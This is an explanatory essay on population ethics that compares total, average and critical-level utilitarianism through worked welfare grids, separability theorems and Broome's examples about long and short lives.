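# Total and Average Utilitarianism: Adding and Averaging Welfare over People and Times

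## Adding and averaging welfare over people and times

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Average utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if its average welfare is higher. Welfare means how well things go for someone, measured on a scale that allows addition across people, so two units for one person and three for another make five. Both views belong to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people live and how well they fare. The two views always agree about outcomes with equal numbers of people, but they can disagree when the numbers differ, as when a couple decides whether to have a child.

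Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, asked how a utilitarian should use whatever influence people have over the size of future populations. If average happiness is positive and stays the same as numbers grow, he thought it clear that more people are better. He believed that many utilitarians had overlooked the harder case, in which numbers rise and the average falls. There, he held, the happiness of the extra people should weigh against the loss to everyone else, so the best population is the one with the greatest total happiness, which is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Political economists of the school of Malthus often assumed instead that the best population is the one with the highest average. The economist Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, likewise counted the number of people among the unknowns in the problem of producing the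 greatest possible happiness.

The question has since come up in public policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) begin *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* with a passage in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks whether society should promote people's total wellbeing, their average wellbeing or something else, and says the answer will make a great difference to its conclusions.

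Most well-known utilitarians have supported total utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, count Hutcheson, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick as at least arguable adherents, and Hudson, de Lazari-Radek, Singer and Gustafsson among its later defenders. They list fewer supporters of the average view, namely Hardin, Harsanyi and, most recently, Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*. Sikora saw considerable grounds for reading Mill as an averagist, but Tarsney and Thomas find the textual evidence inconclusive. Sikora also named Rawls, Rescher and Broad as philosophers who thought the average principle better than the total one, but Rawls was not an averagist. As lecture notes from Pomona College explain, he argued that the parties in his "original position", an imagined choice of principles for a society, would prefer his own two principles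 of justice to average utilitarianism.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, reports that few philosophers today accept the total view outright, though most of the alternatives still add something up, and that almost nobody accepts the average view. Grill himself sees some merit in the average view, because a very high average shows that many people have excellent lives, whereas a very large total may come either from people with excellent lives or from an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), by contrast, derives a generalised total view from two weak dominance conditions, one over risky states and one over individuals. The proof extends a theorem by Harsanyi, himself an averagist, to populations of varying size.

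### A row for each person, a column for each period

Adding and averaging start from the same data. Broome's *The value of living longer* sets out these data in a diagram with a line for each person and time running from left to right. A graph of the person's welfare begins on her line at her birth and stops at her death. Cutting time into short periods turns the diagram into a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each period. Each cell holds a number for the person's welfare in that period, or is blank if she is not alive then. Each number describes a time-slice, one person during one short period. Lifetime welfare is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. On the simplest view, it is the sum of the numbers in her row.

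One small example is enough for nearly everything that follows. Person A lives for four periods at welfare 6, and person B lives for one period at welfare 1. A third person, C, may or may not exist. If she does, she lives for one period at welfare 7.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| B | | 1 | | | 1 |
| C (if she exists) | | | 7 | | 7 |

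When a person does not exist at a time, Broome marks the blank with a non-numerical symbol so that nobody mistakes it for a level of welfare. A zero would mean that the person is alive and that the period is neither good nor bad for them.

The average can rank outcomes differently from the total only because it counts zeros and leaves out blanks. If every blank were filled with a zero, the grid for three possible people and four periods would have twelve cells whether or not C came into existence. The average over cells would then always be the total divided by twelve, so it would rank outcomes exactly as the total does. When blanks are left out, the number of time-slices can vary. If B lived one more period at zero, the total would remain 25, but it would be divided by six time-slices instead of five.

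The grid also relies on an assumption that Sidgwick stated openly, that every pleasure and pain has a definite quantity, positive, negative or zero, and that all these quantities are comparable. Without that, he wrote, the idea of a greatest possible sum would be a mathematical absurdity. Grill doubts that the momentary welfare in a single cell means much on its own, since it is unclear on which date to enter a friendship or an accomplishment, and even someone who cares only about pleasure may care how it is spread over a life. A person who shares this doubt can still write a lifetime figure at the end of each row. All the measures below need only those figures and the lengths of the lives, although the doubt does weaken the case for caring about an average per period.

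### Four ways to reduce the grid to one number

Let N be the number of lives and M the number of time-slices, that is, of cells with a number in them.

- The **total**, T, is the sum of all the numbers in the grid.
- The **life average**, L, is the total divided by the number of lives: L = T/N.
- The **slice average**, S, is the total divided by the number of time-slices: S = T/M.
- The **critical-level value** is the sum, over all lives, of lifetime welfare minus a constant c. This equals T − cN, or N(L − c).

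The constant c is the critical level, the welfare at which adding a life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Blackorby and colleagues are the best-known defenders of ranking outcomes this way, usually with c above zero. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is zero, as Tarsney and Thomas point out.

| Measure | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25 | 32 |
| Life average | 12.5 | 10.67 |
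| Slice average | 5 | 5.33 |
| Critical-level value, c = 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Critical-level value, c = 10 | 5 | 2 |

C's existence raises the total and the slice average but lowers the life average. The two averages disagree because the life average is the slice average multiplied by the mean length of a life. Adding C shortens the mean life from 2.5 periods to 2, so the life average falls from 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 to 5.33 × 2 = 10.67. C's one period is better than any period of A's or B's life, but C's whole life contains far less welfare than A's because it lasts only one period.

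Hurka (1982) observed in *Average Utilitarianisms* that the order of calculation does not affect the total. In the example without C, adding the rows gives 24 + 1 and adding the columns gives 6 + 7 + 6 + 6, both 25. The order does affect averages, and Hurka distinguished six theories on that basis, including the life average. The slice average, which pools all periods of all lives, is a further theory. Tarsney and Thomas consider the life average the most plausible version, and it is usually what "average utilitarianism" means without qualification.

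Total and average welfare rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, because T = N × L. If N is the same in two outcomes, the one with the larger total must also have the larger life average. Critical-level value gives the same ranking, because cN is then the same for both. The two outcomes must have equally many people, but they need not have the same individuals. This is why the survey article *Population Ethics* can start from the claim, shared by utilitarians, that we should promote the sum of wellbeing when the number of people is held constant.

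Even when the number of people is fixed, the slice average is sure to agree with the total only when the number of periods lived is fixed too. If C never exists, adding a second period at welfare 2 to B's life raises the total to 27 and the life average to 13.5, but lowers the slice average from 5 to 4.5.

None of the four measures reflects inequality. If A and B had lifetime welfare of 12.5 each instead of 24 and 1, every figure for them in the table would be the same, as long as the number of periods lived did not change. Sidgwick noticed this and proposed a principle of equal distribution for choosing between two options that contain the same amount of happiness.

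### The effect of one added life

Take a population of N lives with life average L, and add one person whose lifetime welfare is w, leaving everyone else as they were. The total changes by w. The critical-level value changes by w − c. The new life average is the old total plus w, divided by N + 1, so the change in it is

(NL + w)/(N + 1) − L = (w − L)/(N + 1).

For C, the change is (7 − 12.5)/3, or −1.83, so the average falls from 12.5 to 10.67. By the same reasoning, the slice average rises by (7 − 5)/6, or 0.33.

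On the total view, a new life improves the outcome whenever w is above zero, while on the average view w must be above L, a threshold set by how well other people fare. A new life also changes the average less in a larger population. In a population of a million people with the same life average of 12.5, C would still add 7 to the total, but she would lower the average by only about 5.5 millionths of a unit.

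An example from Tarsney and Thomas shows how far the two views can diverge. Ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them at 1 and creates new people with welfare 1.5. The first option brings total welfare to 20 billion, so total utilitarianism favors the second once it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. Average utilitarianism favors the first option however many people the second creates, because the first yields an average of 2 and the second always yields an average below 1.5.

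In Sidgwick's problem, a newcomer with lifetime welfare w also reduces everyone else's combined welfare by d. If there were N people with average lifetime welfare L, the total changes by w − d and the average by (w − d − L)/(N + 1). If w − d keeps shrinking as a country fills up, the average peaks when w − d has fallen to the level of the average itself, while the total keeps rising until w − d reaches zero. So long as the average is positive, the population with the greatest total, which Sidgwick favoured, is therefore larger than the one with the greatest average, which the Malthusians favoured.

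In the example, suppose that C's arrival lowers A's welfare by one unit in each of her four periods. The total still rises, from 25 to 28, because C's 7 units exceed A's loss of 4. The slice average falls from 5 to 4.67, whereas it rose when C's arrival harmed nobody. If A loses two units per period instead, the total also falls, to 24.

### Where zero lies

Total utilitarianism requires a scale of welfare with a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant k to everyone's lifetime welfare changes the total from T to T + kN, a shift that depends on the number of people, N. The life average changes from L to L + k however many people there are, so any two averages stay in the same order.

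With k = −8, the lifetime figures for A, B and C become 16, −7 and −1. Adding C now lowers the total from 9 to 8, so judged by the total it makes things worse, although it was an improvement on the old scale. It still lowers the life average by 1.83, from 4.5 to 2.67.

Anyone who adds welfare across populations of different sizes has to say which life scores zero. The usual answer, and the one in *Population Ethics*, is the neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The value of a new life is then how much better or worse it is than a neutral one. Setting zero eight units too high, at a life worth 8 to the person living it, produces the same ranking as a critical level of 8, since both subtract 8 for every life. The underlying claims differ, because a defender of a positive critical level accepts that a life just above neutral is good for the person living it but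 denies that adding it makes the outcome better.

Sidgwick's answer to his own question depends on such a zero. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, though he granted that thoughtful people had denied it. His evidence was that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils, and that criminal justice is based on the same assumption. This is good evidence that people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whole lives, because a person may dread death even if her life as a whole contains more pain than pleasure. If the average is negative, increasing the population at a constant average lowers the total. The life average stays the same however many people there are, whether it is positive or negative. In a world with nobody in it, the total is zero, but the life average is undefined because it would be zero divided by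 zero. Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their comparisons partly for that reason.

The life average is no longer independent of the zero when the constant k is added to each time-slice instead of each life. A four-period life then changes by 4k and a one-period life by k. With k = −4, A's lifetime welfare drops from 24 to 8, B's from 1 to −3 and C's from 7 to 3. The life average is now 2.5 without C and 2.67 with her, so adding C raises it, whereas on the original scale she lowered it. Adding C raises the slice average on both scales. A life average built from momentary welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero for moments, because that zero determines how much an extra period adds to a life.

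## Value as a sum over windows of space and time

Summing the grid works because each cell, or each whole life, has a value of its own whatever happens elsewhere. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, proposed a general recipe for building up value from separate pieces. The proposal appears under the post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this*, which questions whether a utility function is a good model of an agent's preferences. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. (A Dutch book is a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one, and that together leave the agent worse off.)

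Another participant had argued that utility functions handle sequences of decisions badly if an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, and that treating a whole history as the outcome fixes this but means any behaviour maximises some utility function. This participant preferred to speak of reward, a score for each step of a decision process. The commenter suggested a more general form, in which utility is a weighted sum of local values, each depending on a small region of the world. The commenter's examples were reward per time step and "(average/total) utilitarianism".

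### How the sum works

The recipe needs a window, meaning a bounded region of space and time, and a scoring rule that gives a number to whatever the window contains, regardless of what lies outside it. For utilitarianism the commenter chose a window the size of a person. If someone is in the window, the score is how happy she is, or how well her life satisfies her preferences, or some other measure of her welfare. If nobody is there, the score is zero or some other default. The window slides over the whole of space-time, and the value of the world is the sum

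U = Σ a(x) s(x),

where x runs over the positions of the window, s(x) is the score at position x, and a(x) is the weight of that position.

"Person-sized" doesn't specify how much time the window covers. The commenter allowed windows of several time steps but thought they were rarely important. On the grid, a window can be a single cell, a row or a column, and all three give the same total for persons A and B.

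| Window | What it shows | Scores for A and B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | One person in one period | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 25 |
| One row | One whole life | 24, 1 | 25 |
| One column | Everyone alive in one period | 6, 7, 6, 6 | 25 |

The choice of window matters when the score is not simply the welfare in the window. Suppose the score is the square root of that welfare, so that a gain counts for less when welfare is already high. A life with welfare 5 in each of two periods and a life with 9 and then 1 both have lifetime welfare 10, so a whole-life window scores them equally. One-period windows give about 4.47 to the first life and 4 to the second. A whole-life window can distinguish a life that gets better from one with the same welfare levels in reverse order, but one-period windows with equal weights cannot.

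A literal sliding window counts some things more than once. Suppose a two-period window scores the sum of its contents and moves along A's row one period at a time, starting with only her first period inside it and ending with only her last. The scores are 6, 12, 12, 12 and 6. They add up to 48, twice her lifetime welfare, because each period falls inside two windows. Multiplying each score by one half corrects this. Whole lives are harder to score because they differ in length, so no single window size fits them all. The scoring rule must count each life once, for instance by scoring only windows that begin at someone's birth.

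The default score acts as a critical level. Suppose there are K positions, each holding one whole life or nobody, and the default is d. With N lives and total welfare T, the sum is T + d(K − N) = (T − dN) + dK. If K is the same whatever anyone does, dK doesn't affect the ranking, and T − dN is critical-level value with c = d. With a default of 5, C's existence replaces a 5 with a 7 and raises the sum by 2, as it does critical-level value at c = 5. A default of zero gives total utilitarianism. In an infinite space-time, any nonzero default makes the sum infinite when only finitely many people exist, so only zero works there.

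With one-period windows, a default of 5 applies to each period separately. A second period at welfare 2 would then reduce how much B's life adds to total value, even though that period is good for her.

Columns raise a further difficulty. The participant who favoured reward pointed out that, if reward need not be observable, the reward at each step could be everyone's net happiness at that step. The commenter found this much less objectionable, but held that relativity still undermines the idea of a state of the world at a time. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) explain the physics in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, while discussing a different proposal. When two events are so far apart that light could not travel from one to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first, and therefore about which time-slices belong in the same column. This does not change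 the plain total, because each time-slice falls in exactly one column however an observer draws them, but it may change a sum that gives later columns less weight. The advocate of reward replied that people manage to reason about agents at a human scale without relativity. That seems right about how agents think, but it does not answer the objection if the sum is meant to measure the value of a whole universe.

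### Why the average is not a window sum

The proposal works for total utilitarianism as the commenter claimed, with every weight equal to 1 and a default of zero. The average requires a weight of 1/N on every life, where N is the number of people in the whole world, and no person-sized window contains that information. Calculating the average therefore takes two sums over windows, one of welfare and one of the number of people, with a value of 1 wherever there is a person and 0 elsewhere. The life average is the first sum divided by the second, and an extra person changes both.

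Even a less obvious scoring rule can't give a single sum that ranks outcomes as the average does, as a small example shows. One person at welfare 5 has a higher average than two people at 6 and 3, whose average is 4.5. Adding ten people at welfare 0 to each side reverses the order.

| | One person at 5 | Two people at 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the ten | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average with the ten | 0.45 | 0.75 |
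| Total, with or without the ten | 5 | 9 |

Let s(w) be the score of a life at welfare w, and d the default. The first option has one more empty position than the second, so matching the first row of the table requires

s(5) + d > s(6) + s(3).

Matching the second row requires

s(5) + d + 10s(0) < s(6) + s(3) + 10s(0).

Subtracting 10s(0) from both sides of the second line gives a result that contradicts the first, so no scores and no default can reproduce the average. If k people at welfare z join both sides, the order reverses exactly when k(4 − z) is greater than 1, so the added group need not be especially large or miserable. One person at zero is enough, giving averages of 2.5 and 3. Adding any number of people at 4 or above leaves the order unchanged.

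Letting the weights depend on the whole world would permit a weight of 1/N, but it would also permit almost any other way of valuing worlds. To give a world any desired value, one could divide that value by the sum of the world's scores, provided the sum is not zero, and use the result as the weight on every window. The proposal would then rule out no more than a utility function over whole histories does. With fixed weights, the average fits the proposal when every option contains the same number of people, since 1/N is then the same for every option.

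### From separability to a sum

The ten people at zero exist and fare the same on both sides, yet their presence changes which side has the higher average. Ranking populations by average welfare is therefore not separable, in the sense Tarsney and Thomas define. Let X, Y and Z be populations, described only by how many people there are at each welfare level, and let X + Z be the population that combines X and Z. A ranking is separable if, for any X, Y and Z, X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y. A ranking is additive if there is a function f such that the better population is always the one with the larger sum of f(w), where w is each person's welfare. Every additive ranking is separable, since Z adds the same amount to both sums.

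The converse needs more assumptions. Tarsney and colleagues state it as a known theorem, crediting Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) and Thomas (2022). If a ranking is fully separable between individuals and also satisfies anonymity, completeness, Pareto and continuity, it belongs to the "critical-level generalized utilitarian" family. These rankings compare outcomes by the sum of f(w) − f(c) over everyone who exists, where w is a person's welfare, f is a continuous, increasing function and c is a critical level. If f(w) = w, the result is critical-level utilitarianism, or total utilitarianism when c is zero. If f rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, the result is prioritarianism, on which a gain of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

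Each of the four other conditions excludes something that separability alone would allow.

- Anonymity: exchanging two people's welfare levels leaves an outcome exactly as good. Without it, a sum could give people different weights, for example by counting the decision-maker's own children twice.
- Completeness: of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Critical-range utilitarianism is separable but incomplete, because it ranks one outcome above another only if every critical level in some range does so. With a range from 5 to 10, adding C to A and B is neither better nor worse, since it raises critical-level value at c = 5 and lowers it at c = 10.
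- Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some of them and worse for none, then it is better. This is why f must increase. A ranking that preferred every life to be as close as possible to welfare 10 would still be a sum, but it would violate Pareto.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after small enough changes in people's welfare. Consider a ranking that first minimises the number of people below zero and uses total welfare only to break ties. Two people at 0 and 1,000 are better off on this ranking than two people at 0 and 0, but the order reverses if the first person in the first pair drops below zero by any amount, however tiny. The ranking is separable, but no single sum represents it.

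Separability leads to a sum, at least if value changes smoothly with each person's welfare. To see why, consider a fixed population of three or more people. Any two of them have an exchange rate, which is how many times as much a small gain to one counts as an equal gain to the other. Separability requires this rate to depend only on the welfare of those two people. A ranking that weights people by their position violates this requirement. Suppose the weights are 3 for the worst-off of three people, 2 for the next and 1 for the best-off. A gain to someone at 5 then counts twice as much as a gain to someone at 10 when the third person is at 0, but only one and a half times as much when the third person is at 20.

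The rate between the first and second person must equal the rate between the first and third multiplied by the rate between the third and second. The third person's welfare cannot affect the answer, so we can fix it at any level. One factor then depends only on the first person's welfare and the other only on the second's. So a small gain to anyone has a weight that depends only on her own welfare, and anonymity makes this weight the same function for everyone. Adding up the weights from some starting level to w gives f(w), and the sum of f(w) over everyone ranks the outcomes.

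For example, if f is the square root of welfare, a small gain has weight 1/2 for someone at welfare level 1, 1/4 for someone at 4 and 1/8 for someone at 16. The rate between the people at 4 and 16 is 2. Going through the person at 1 gives the same rate, since 1/2 × 4 = 2.

Comparing populations of different sizes also requires a welfare level c at which adding a person to some population X leaves the outcome equally good. Completeness and continuity guarantee that such a level exists if some newcomers would make X better and others would make it worse. Separability then makes c the same for every other population Y. Adding Y to both sides of the comparison shows that X + Y with the newcomer is as good as X + Y without her, and removing X from both sides then shows that Y with the newcomer is as good as Y alone.

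We can therefore compare any two populations by adding people with welfare c to the smaller one until both have the same number of people. With f(w) = w and c = 5, adding such a person to A and B gives 24 + 1 + 5 = 30, which is 2 less than the sum with C.

Average utilitarianism satisfies the other four conditions, so the theorem's case against it depends entirely on separability. One reason to accept separability is that how well ancient Egyptians fared seems to have no bearing on whether to have a child today. But full separability is a stronger claim. Tarsney and colleagues describe a relational egalitarian view on which inequality is bad only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. On that view, it might be wrong to create someone with a slightly good life if she would be much worse off than the rest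 of her community. The view is not separable, but they do not find it implausible in the way that caring about the Egyptians is.

Larger windows could accommodate such a view. A window covering two people could receive a lower score when they were related and unequal. The value of the world would still be a sum over windows, though no longer over people. Average utilitarianism would need a window covering the whole population, however large, so the sum would have only one term.

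### Separating people and times together

A ranking can also be separable between times, so that periods in which two options are alike never affect which option is better. On the grid, separability between people applies to rows and separability between times applies to columns. Some rankings have only one of these properties. A prioritarian ranking that adds up the square roots of people's lifetime welfare is separable only between people, because whether it is better to help one person or another in period 1 can depend on which of them does worse in period 2. A ranking that adds up the welfare of the worst-off person in each period is separable only between times, because whether it is better for someone to gain a unit in period 1 or in period 2 can depend on other people's welfare.

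A ranking with both properties must be a sum over single cells, given the same smoothness as before. Suppose D and E both live through periods 1 and 2, and perhaps others. Because rows are separable, the exchange rate between D's welfare in period 1 and D's welfare in period 2 depends only on D's row. One can also find this rate by trading D's period 1 for E's period 1, then E's period 1 for E's period 2, and finally E's period 2 for D's period 2. These three rates depend only on the first column, E's row and the second column, respectively. Since both calculations must give the same answer, the rate can depend only on the cells they share, which are D's cells for periods 1 and 2.

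The same reasoning applies to cells belonging to different people in different periods. The earlier argument then turns these exchange rates into a sum with one term per cell. If the ranking treats all people and all periods alike, every term uses the same function f. If some welfare level would be equally good in place of a blank cell, the blank cell receives that level's score, which is the default in the window proposal. Such a ranking can't give priority to people whose lives go badly as a whole, or give extra value to lives that improve over time.

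The columns can represent possible states of the world instead of periods, with each cell showing how one person would fare in one state. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) study how to rank lotteries over people's welfare. Harsanyi had derived ranking by expected total utility from expected utility theory, a Pareto principle and impartiality. They build on his theorem but use weaker axioms that do not assume expected utility theory. For a fixed population, these axioms are compatible with any ranking of risk-free outcomes that treats people impartially, including egalitarian rankings that weight people by position. Adding strong separability yields essentially expected total utility, although the utilities may be vectors instead of single numbers.

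McCarthy and colleagues show that, given their axioms, strong separability is essentially equivalent to strong independence, the central axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which is better. Possibilities that two options share therefore don't affect which is better, much as people they share don't under separability. McCarthy and colleagues note that Mongin and Pivato (2015) also derive independence from a Pareto condition, in a somewhat different framework.

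These results do not settle whether times should be treated the same way as people. Temkin, in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, argues that people, space and time should each be treated differently. In some cases he would give people priority over space and time, and in others, more controversially, he would give time priority over people. Broome objects to separability between times because valuing each time on its own cannot take proper account of how long people live.

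## Long lives and short lives with the same total welfare

Broome bases this objection on a pair of populations. In both, exactly two people are alive at every moment, and everyone has the same constant welfare throughout her life, but lives in one population last twice as long. The pair simplifies a demographic transition, in which a country moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. In real transitions the death rate falls first, so the population also grows. Broome leaves this growth out so that only the length of lives differs.

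Broome's seminar talk *Population, separability, and discounting* uses lives of four years and two years. If welfare is 1 per year, four years of each population look like this.

| | Long-lived | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 2 people, four years each | 4 people, two years each |
| Total | 8 | 8 |
| Slice average | 1 | 1 |
| Life average | 4 | 2 |

Broome expects most people to think the long-lived population is better. It has a higher life average, but both populations have the same total and slice average.

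### Valuing times first or lives first

One way to value a whole grid is by columns. We first value everyone's welfare at each time, without regard to other times, and then combine these snapshot valuations. People do something like this whenever they describe how a country's health improves from year to year. The other way is by rows, where we first value each person's life and then combine these values.

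Either route works only if every piece has a value of its own and these values together settle the value of the whole. For the column route, the value of the grid must have the form

V = F(v₁, v₂, …, v_T),

where v₁ depends only on who is alive in period 1 and how well off they are then, and likewise for the other periods, and F rises whenever one of these values rises. Broome calls this weak separability. It demands less than the separability that leads to a sum, because F can combine the periods in other ways.

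Even this weak condition implies that the two populations are equally good. In both populations, every column contains two people at welfare 1. If the ranking treats people alike, each period therefore has the same value in both, and F gives the same result, even if it discounts later years or gives extra weight to the worst year. Births and deaths don't create a difference either, because Broome stipulates that each person comes into existence at midnight, just as her predecessor goes out of existence, so exactly two people are always alive.

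A row shows how long a person's life is, so the row route can take account of length. Broome supports this route with the principle of personal good, on which the value of an outcome depends only on how well off each person in it is. We can then work out each person's lifetime welfare first and ignore the rest of the grid. The life average also fits this route because it uses only lifetime figures, although background populations can reverse its rankings.

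Working by rows can still favor shorter lives. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's lifetime welfare gets 4 for the long-lived population and about 5.66 for the short-lived one, so prefers the short lives.

The column route also gives no weight to inequality between whole lives. Suppose that in one population half the people live for two years at welfare 1 and half live for two years at welfare 2. In another, everyone has a year at 1 followed by a year at 2. Births can be staggered so that, at every time in both populations, one person is at 1 and one is at 2. The snapshots are then identical, but lifetime welfare is 2 or 4 in the first population and 3 for everyone in the second. The row route, by contrast, does not count the gap between young and old when everyone's life follows the same pattern. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome accepts that separability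 between lives is a substantive assumption that excludes a particular view about why inequality is bad.

### Separatism

Someone could accept that the long-lived and short-lived populations are equally good. Broome calls this position separatism. A separatist values the welfare in any extra years a person lives, but gives no added value to those years belonging to someone who is already alive. If a person died and a new person took her place with the same welfare, the separatist would think the outcome just as good as if the first person had lived on.

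The simplest separatist theory is complete utilitarianism, which values a population by the sum of welfare over all its time-slices. Total utilitarianism is equivalent to this theory if lifetime welfare is the sum of the welfare in a life's time-slices. Broome argues that economists commit themselves to a discounted version of complete utilitarianism when they use the Ramsey formula, their standard formula for discounting future goods. The formula follows from a value function that multiplies each person's welfare at a time by the number of people alive and adds the discounted results over time. Broome has not proved that only this value function leads to the formula, but he is fairly sure that no significantly different one does.

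Broome describes separatism as an extreme version of the view that personal identity does not matter, which Parfit defended in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists only of physical and psychological connections. This makes it less clear why it should matter whether two good years belong to one person or two. But those connections hold within a life and mostly not between lives, so someone who cares about them can still prefer the longer lives. Broome accepts that further arguments might lead from Parfit's view to separatism, but he rejects separatism as implausible.

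That rejection depends on intuition. A separatist might reply that we prefer long lives because early death usually brings grief, fear and abandoned plans. The example excludes these effects by making welfare equal. Broome thinks most people would still rather extend existing lives than create new ones, at least within limits, even if the new people would enjoy the same welfare that the existing people would have gained.

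### Spreading the value of longevity over moments

Those who measure health might try to keep snapshot valuations by treating life expectancy as part of a person's health, and therefore as part of her welfare at every time. This works for the original pair, because each snapshot gains 4 + 4 in the long-lived population but only 2 + 2 in the short-lived one.

Broome's second example shows why it fails in general. Two people are again alive at every time, at the same constant welfare. In the equal population, everyone lives for two years. In the unequal population, one of the two people alive at any time has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. Over six years, each population contains twelve years of life.

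| | Equal population | Unequal population |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 6 people, two years each | 6 people for one year, 2 for three |
| Total, at welfare 1 a year | 12 | 12 |
| Slice average | 1 | 1 |
| Life average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Critical-level value, c = 0.5 | 9 | 8 |

Broome holds that, setting aside any separate value in everyone's living equally long, anyone who values longevity must prefer the equal population, since it divides the same twelve years among fewer people. Crediting life expectancy to each moment does not produce this preference, because it adds 2 + 2 at every time in the equal population and 1 + 3 in the unequal one, so the two still tie.

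The tie arises because people who live longer appear in more snapshots. A three-year life receives a credit of 3 in each of three years, or 9 in all, while a one-year life receives a credit of 1. Over the six years, the credits add up to 24 in both populations. The populations still tie if we count only the years a person has left. A three-year life then receives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, a two-year life 2 + 1 = 3 and a one-year life 1, so each population's total is 18.

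In any case, Broome doubts that such credits are justified, because longevity seems to him a feature of a whole life and not of any moment in it. Someone who already knew how good a population was could always divide that value among its moments, but doing so would not help anyone work out the value.

Broome also considers Iwao Hirose's proposal to subtract, at the time of a person's death, the welfare she would have had if she had lived on. A person who dies after two good years, and could have had two more, scores 2 − 2 = 0. Broome objects that this counts the lost years twice, since they are already missing from the total. The proposal can also favour a longer life that is worse for the person living it. If she instead lives two more years at −0.25 each and dies at the end of her natural span, she scores 1.5 instead of 0, although those last two years are bad for her.

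Another approach is to date a harm by its cause, for example by assigning an early death to the year of the epidemic that led to it. Broome illustrates the difficulty with two epidemics in successive years, each of which kills a tenth of a population that starts at one million. The first kills 100,000 people and the second 90,000. Preventing only the first would save 90,000 lives, because the second would then kill 100,000. Preventing only the second would also save 90,000. If each epidemic's harm is the number of lives that preventing it would save, the two harms add up to 180,000 deaths, but 190,000 people died. Broome points out that 90,000 is still the right figure for deciding whether to prevent the first epidemic. Decisions require only comparisons between whole outcomes, so the failure of dated valuations matters more for health statistics than for policy.

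### Charging a critical level once per life

Critical-level value is still a sum over lives, but it favours longer lives in both of Broome's examples. With c = 0.5, the equal population scores 12 − 3 = 9 and the unequal one 12 − 4 = 8. The long-lived population scores 8 − 1 = 7 and the short-lived one 8 − 2 = 6. When two populations have the same total, the one with fewer lives scores higher by c times the difference in the number of lives.

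In the seminar, Broome gives each charge a date, which qualifies his earlier view that the benefit of longevity has no date. If the charge falls at death, each year of the short-lived population with staggered births is worth 2 − c, because someone dies every year. In the long-lived population, some years are worth 2 − c and others are worth 2. Adding up the years then gives the right ranking. But a snapshot must then record that someone is dying as well as how well off she is, because a column that shows only welfare levels still looks the same in both populations.

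Broome prefers to put the charge at a person's creation and spread it over the time she takes to become a person. He wants to explain why many people think the death of a young adult is worse than the death of an infant. Suppose a full life has four periods at welfare 1, becoming a person takes the first two, and the charge c is 3. A full life then adds 4 − 3 = 1 to the value of the world. A life that ends after two periods adds 2 − 3 = −1, and one that ends after a single period adds 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The young adult's death therefore makes the outcome worse by 2 and the infant's by 1.5. The explanation works only if c/2 is greater than the welfare of one period. With c = 3, the standard is demanding, because adding a life at this level makes the world better only if the life lasts more than three of its four periods.

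When total welfare is equal, a critical level favours the population with fewer lives, even if living longer is worse for the people in it. If welfare in the original pair were −1 a year instead of 1, a critical level of 0.5 would give the long-lived population −9 and the short-lived one −10, and so favour the population in which each person suffers for twice as long. The life average would favour the short lives, which score −2, over the long ones, which score −4. Someone who values longevity because long lives are good for people has no reason to want it here, so the life average fits the intuition better in this case.

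### The conclusion of *Weighing Lives*

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome defends a critical-level theory. Cullity (2005) explains in a review that the theory uses two neutral levels. The first is the level of momentary welfare at which living on is neither better nor worse for a person than dying. Broome sets this level at zero and defines lifetime welfare as the sum of momentary welfare on that scale. The second is the critical level, c, which applies to whole lives.

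The same constant, c, therefore determines both how much longevity matters and how good a new life must be. A value of c close to zero gives longevity almost no weight, while a high value makes it bad to create people whose lives are good for them. Vallentyne gives an example with c = 2 in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*. Two people at −1 score −6, while seven people at 1 score −7, so two lives of suffering count as better than seven good lives. Lowering c reduces this problem but brings back the conclusion that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Bykvist (2007) argues that Broome's theory seems bound to have one of these two kinds of counterintuitive implication.

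Broome also finds it hard to accommodate an intuition that he takes seriously. As Rabinowicz notes in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Broome acknowledges that people often regard adding a person as neutral over a range of welfare levels. Cullity shows that neutrality here cannot mean that the outcomes with and without the person are equally good. If three people are at 10 and adding anyone at a level from 0 to 10 leaves the outcome equally good, then adding someone at 10 and adding someone at 1 must be equally good. But the same person could be added in both cases, and 10 is better for her than 1.

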